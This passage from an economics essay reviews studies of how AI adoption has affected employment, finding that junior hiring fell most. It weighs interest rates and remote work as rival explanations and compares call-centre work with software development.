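Hosseini and Lichtinger also compared juniors with seniors inside each firm. Suppose that junior employment falls by 5 percent and senior employment rises by 6 percent at an adopter, while they rise by 2 and 4 percent at a similar firm without AI. The relative loss for juniors is

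(−5 − 6) − (2 − 4) = −9 percentage points

This comparison cancels out anything that affects a whole firm equally, such as a bad year for sales. It also gave a relative decline of about 9 percent. As in the payroll data, firms mainly hired fewer juniors rather than dismissing those they already had.

Babina and colleagues found the opposite for AI investment between 2010 and 2018, when the junior share of the workforce grew. One likely reason is that the earlier systems mostly made predictions, while language models can write the first draft of a report or a program, which was often a junior employee's job. Consistent with this explanation, adopters became less likely after 2023 to list exposed tasks in advertisements for junior posts, with no similar change for senior ones.

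Juniors lose most, even though AI usually helps them most in experiments. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review from the Stanford research institute SIEPR, describes a call centre where an AI assistant let novice and less-skilled agents resolve 30 percent more problems an hour but did nothing for the most skilled. If ten novices can do the work of 13, a call centre with a fixed number of calls needs fewer novices. Juniors could make up for this by taking over some of their seniors' tasks, but Hosseini and Lichtinger found little sign of that in job advertisements.

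Junior employment fell most among graduates of middle-ranking universities and less among those from the most and least prestigious ones. Employers may still compete for graduates of the most prestigious universities and pay those from the least prestigious too little to make replacing them worthwhile, but this is a guess.

Juniors' employment began to fall in early 2023, when the models were weak and few firms had reorganised around them, which makes it harder to argue that AI was already doing juniors' work. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to take over soon, since it is easier not to hire people than to dismiss them later. Firms that expected too much of AI may start hiring juniors again.

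### Studies that find little effect

Most studies of the whole workforce find small effects or none. SIEPR's review reports that unemployment among workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations has risen by 0.77 percentage points since 2022, slightly less than the 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth. In a US Census Bureau survey, only 5 percent of firms reported that AI had affected their employment, and as many reported gains as losses.

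Executives expect larger but still modest effects. The Atlanta Fed (2026) found that 78 percent of American firms were using AI, and that executives expected it to reduce headcount by 1.2 percent over three years, or 12 jobs in a company of 1,000. Research in Denmark, which Frank and colleagues cite, linked surveys of workers to official pay records. Almost everyone used chatbots at workplaces that supported their use, but the researchers found no measurable effect on earnings.

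These findings are compatible with a large effect on young workers. People aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4 percent of employment in the Stanford lab's sample, and about 57 percent of them worked in the two most exposed fifths. If that group is 21 points smaller, relative to its starting size, than it would have been, the effect on total employment is only

0.074 × 0.57 × 0.21 ≈ 0.9 percent

over three and a half years. A survey of the whole economy could easily miss a change of that size, particularly if employers hired more people of other ages instead.

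### Exposed jobs were weakening before ChatGPT

Frank and colleagues used unemployment insurance claims from January 2015 to October 2025 to estimate the chance that a worker in each broad group of occupations was claiming benefits. In occupations exposed to AI, this chance began to rise in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, and levelled off after the release. If ChatGPT had caused the rise, the rise should have started later and continued as more firms adopted AI.

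The US central bank began raising interest rates in March 2022, which makes borrowing more expensive and tends to slow hiring. Once Frank and colleagues accounted for interest rates, the period after ChatGPT's release explained almost none of the remaining change. If they had left interest rates out, ChatGPT would have appeared to have a large effect.

New graduates often can't claim unemployment insurance, so Frank and colleagues also examined about 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. Graduates from 2021 onwards entered exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier graduates, and this decline also began before ChatGPT's release. After the release, graduates who had studied more of the material that language models handle well found work sooner, and they earned more in their first jobs if those jobs were highly exposed. This is evidence against the idea that AI had made their knowledge worthless,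 though people who choose such courses may also be more employable for other reasons.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that exposed jobs behaved differently before ChatGPT. Relative to the least exposed occupations, young workers' employment in the most exposed ones boomed during the pandemic and has fallen by about 30 percentage points from its mid-2020 peak. They estimate that the first 13 points reversed the boom and the other 17 took relative employment below its pre-pandemic level. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), they argue that interest rates are a poor explanation for the decline because it fell so heavily on entry-level hiring. The gap between the most and least exposed occupations also kept widening after rates peaked.

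With the strictest controls, however, the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024. The Stanford lab now attributes the earlier losses mostly to causes other than AI. By 2024, AI models were much better and many more firms used them, so AI is a more plausible cause of the later losses.

### Remote work as a rival explanation

Fortune (2026) reports that the share of new hires who are junior has fallen 8 to 11 percentage points below its 2019 level in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. The figures come from *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026), which examined 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in those countries. Lambert and Schindler argue that remote work explains much of the decline. New employees need supervision and learn by watching colleagues, and both are harder when everyone is at home, so a firm with many remote workers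 has a reason to hire people who already know the job.

Lambert and Schindler found a rank correlation of 0.77 between a job's exposure to AI and its exposure to remote work, so a study that looks only at AI will credit it with part of the effect of remote work. If both kinds of exposure are on the same scale, then roughly

apparent AI effect = true AI effect + (0.77 × remote-work effect)

If AI had no effect and remote work lowered the junior share of hires by 5 points, a study of AI alone would still attribute a fall of almost 4 points to AI. Similarly, a study of remote work alone would attribute AI's effect to remote work.

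Considered separately, exposure to AI and exposure to remote work each predicted that the junior share of new hires would fall about 5 percentage points more by 2025 in occupations two standard deviations more exposed. When Lambert and Schindler entered both in the same calculation, the effect of remote work remained, while the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. Financial analysts, for example, can work from home much more easily than carpenters. For every 20 people hired, employers had replaced about one more junior hire with a senior one in financial analysis than in carpentry.

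Lambert and Schindler also looked at whether firms offered remote work, not just whether their jobs could be done remotely. Firms that advertised remote or hybrid work in 2021 and 2022 later hired a smaller share of juniors than firms with similar jobs that had not. This makes it hard to dismiss remote work as a stand-in for AI exposure. But Lambert and Schindler do not rule out large effects of AI, since they studied only the balance between junior and senior hiring, and only up to 2025.

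Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated their analysis with Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work. The difference between the most and least exposed young workers shrank only from 18 points to 15. They also found slower growth in exposed jobs that are hard to do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. The two teams used different records, and one measured employment while the other measured the mix of new hires, so each could be right about its own data.

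The two explanations may also be connected. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* argues that remote work split junior jobs into standard tasks that software could take over. A manager who has to explain a task in writing to someone at home has already written most of the instructions a language model needs. Steele and Cruz cite some evidence for this. Firms that moved further towards remote work during the pandemic later mentioned AI slightly more often in their job advertisements. Some of the effect that Lambert and Schindler attribute to remote work may therefore have come through AI.

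### Firms that spend heavily on AI and hire more

Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026), in *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, found that firms hire more people after they start paying for AI. They matched records from Ramp, a company that handles card payments and bills for businesses, with Revelio Labs' employment data for 21,559 American firms. They counted a firm as an adopter once it had spent at least $100 a month on AI for three months in a row.

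At the third of AI adopters that spent most per employee, headcount was 10.2 percent higher over the next two years than at similar firms that adopted later. Entry-level employment was 12 percent higher. The other two-thirds showed no clear change.

Steele and Cruz doubt that AI caused this growth, because even the heavy spenders paid only about $33 a month per employee. A firm with 100 employees would spend $3,300 a month on AI at that rate, while hiring ten more people at $60,000 a year each would cost it $50,000 a month. Spending that little on AI might bring in enough money to pay for the hiring, but it is more likely that firms expecting to grow bought software and hired people at the same time. Kharazian and colleagues report that adopters were already larger, more technical and faster-growing.

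Comparing early adopters with later ones removes only part of this problem. A start-up that raises money in March may hire staff and buy AI in April, while a similar company raises money and does the same the following year. AI will appear to have caused the first company's growth, even though the new funding paid for both the staff and the AI.

The results seem to contradict those of Hosseini and Lichtinger, who also used Revelio's data, but the firms studied differ. The firms that advertised for AI specialists were over four times as large as the average firm in the data, while Ramp's customers lean towards technology companies. A young software company might hire graduates while a large insurer stops. Graduates would then still find work, but more of it would be at younger, riskier firms.

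### Call-centre agents and software developers

Call-centre agents and software developers both do work that is highly exposed to automation, but American customer service representatives earn a median of about $43,000 a year and software developers about $133,000. If high pay made an occupation more likely to be automated, developers should have lost jobs before call-centre agents.

So far, the lower-paid occupation has done worse. Revelio Labs found in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) that worldwide call-centre employment was 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. Moving work abroad can't explain the worldwide decline, since it would leave the total much the same, but better websites could explain some of it. In the middle-income countries that Revelio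 studied, half of the agents who changed jobs went to other customer service, sales or office work, usually for less pay.

AI has taken over at least as much of the work in software. Anthropic said in an October 2026 securities filing, reported by Infobae, that Claude wrote over 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September. But American employment in coding occupations was still growing in 2026, though more slowly than before, according to SIEPR's review. Over the previous year, job advertisements for developers had increased faster than those for other occupations.

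Developers can still have work to do when Claude writes 90 percent of the code. Anthropic also said that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. An engineer who contributed 100 lines a day then would now contribute about 4,500. Claude would write 4,050 of those and the engineer up to 450, which is more than the original total. In practice, engineers now spend more of their time directing and checking Claude. More code doesn't necessarily mean more useful software, and Anthropic is an extreme case because it makes the tool.

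Demand probably explains much of the difference between software and customer service jobs. Companies want more software than they could afford, so they order more when code gets cheaper, but hardly anyone wants to call customer service more often. Call centres also lose many of their staff every year, so they can shrink quickly by not replacing those who leave.

The averages for both occupations do not show the fall among their youngest workers. In the ADP data, the base pay of developers aged 22 to 25 grew somewhat faster than that of older developers after ChatGPT's release, though the difference later narrowed. If firms stop hiring the lowest-paid beginners, the average pay of the remaining young developers rises even if nobody gets a raise, so the faster growth does not necessarily mean that young developers were in greater demand.

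### Layoffs that companies attribute to AI

Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). That is about 5,000 a month. American employers lay off or dismiss roughly 1.7 million people in an ordinary month, so AI would account for about 0.3 percent of the total.

Companies' explanations for job cuts are unreliable because AI sounds better to investors than weak sales or careless hiring, as the argument over Block's cuts showed. According to SIEPR's review, some companies also cut staff to free up money for AI. Those workers lose their jobs because of AI, but no software has taken over their work. A company that spends an extra $100 million on data centres may cut its marketing department to pay for them, whether or not AI can do marketing.

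The count also leaves out reduced hiring, which appears to be the main way AI lowers employment. A firm that stops recruiting graduates lays nobody off and doesn't have to give a reason. Human resources executives say that AI's effects are more visible in merged roles and avoided hiring than in dismissals. The figure of 208,000 could therefore understate the number of jobs lost, even if it overstates the number of people AI replaced.

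Some manual workers have gained from the same boom. Goldman estimates that construction employment tied to data centres is 319,000 jobs above its previous trend, which is more than all the layoffs Goldman counted. These jobs may last only as long as companies keep building.

### Rank within an occupation

A junior analyst at an investment bank has a prestigious occupation but a low rank, a distinction the inversion argument omits. The evidence so far suggests that office occupations, many of them well paid, are more exposed to AI than manual ones, and that within office occupations the most junior workers have lost the most. A 23-year-old developer may be more likely to lose their job than an experienced receptionist who earns half as much.

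Average figures for an occupation can hide this. Suppose a firm employs ten senior developers at $200,000 and ten juniors at $100,000, so average pay is $150,000. If the firm cuts the number of juniors to six and gives nobody a raise, average pay rises to $162,500. The occupation now looks more prosperous, although a fifth of its jobs have gone.

It is less clear why senior workers have been safer. They may have skills that AI lacks, or firms may find it easier to stop hiring than to dismiss people. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that starting pay for older recruits rose slightly faster in jobs exposed to AI than elsewhere. This suggests that employers still want their experience, and that the difficulty of dismissing people is not the full explanation.

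If a law firm halves its intake of trainees for five years, it will later have about half as many experienced lawyers of its own to promote. It could pay more to recruit them from other firms, but this won't work if those firms have cut their intake too. A shortage would raise senior lawyers' pay and give the firm a stronger reason to automate their work.
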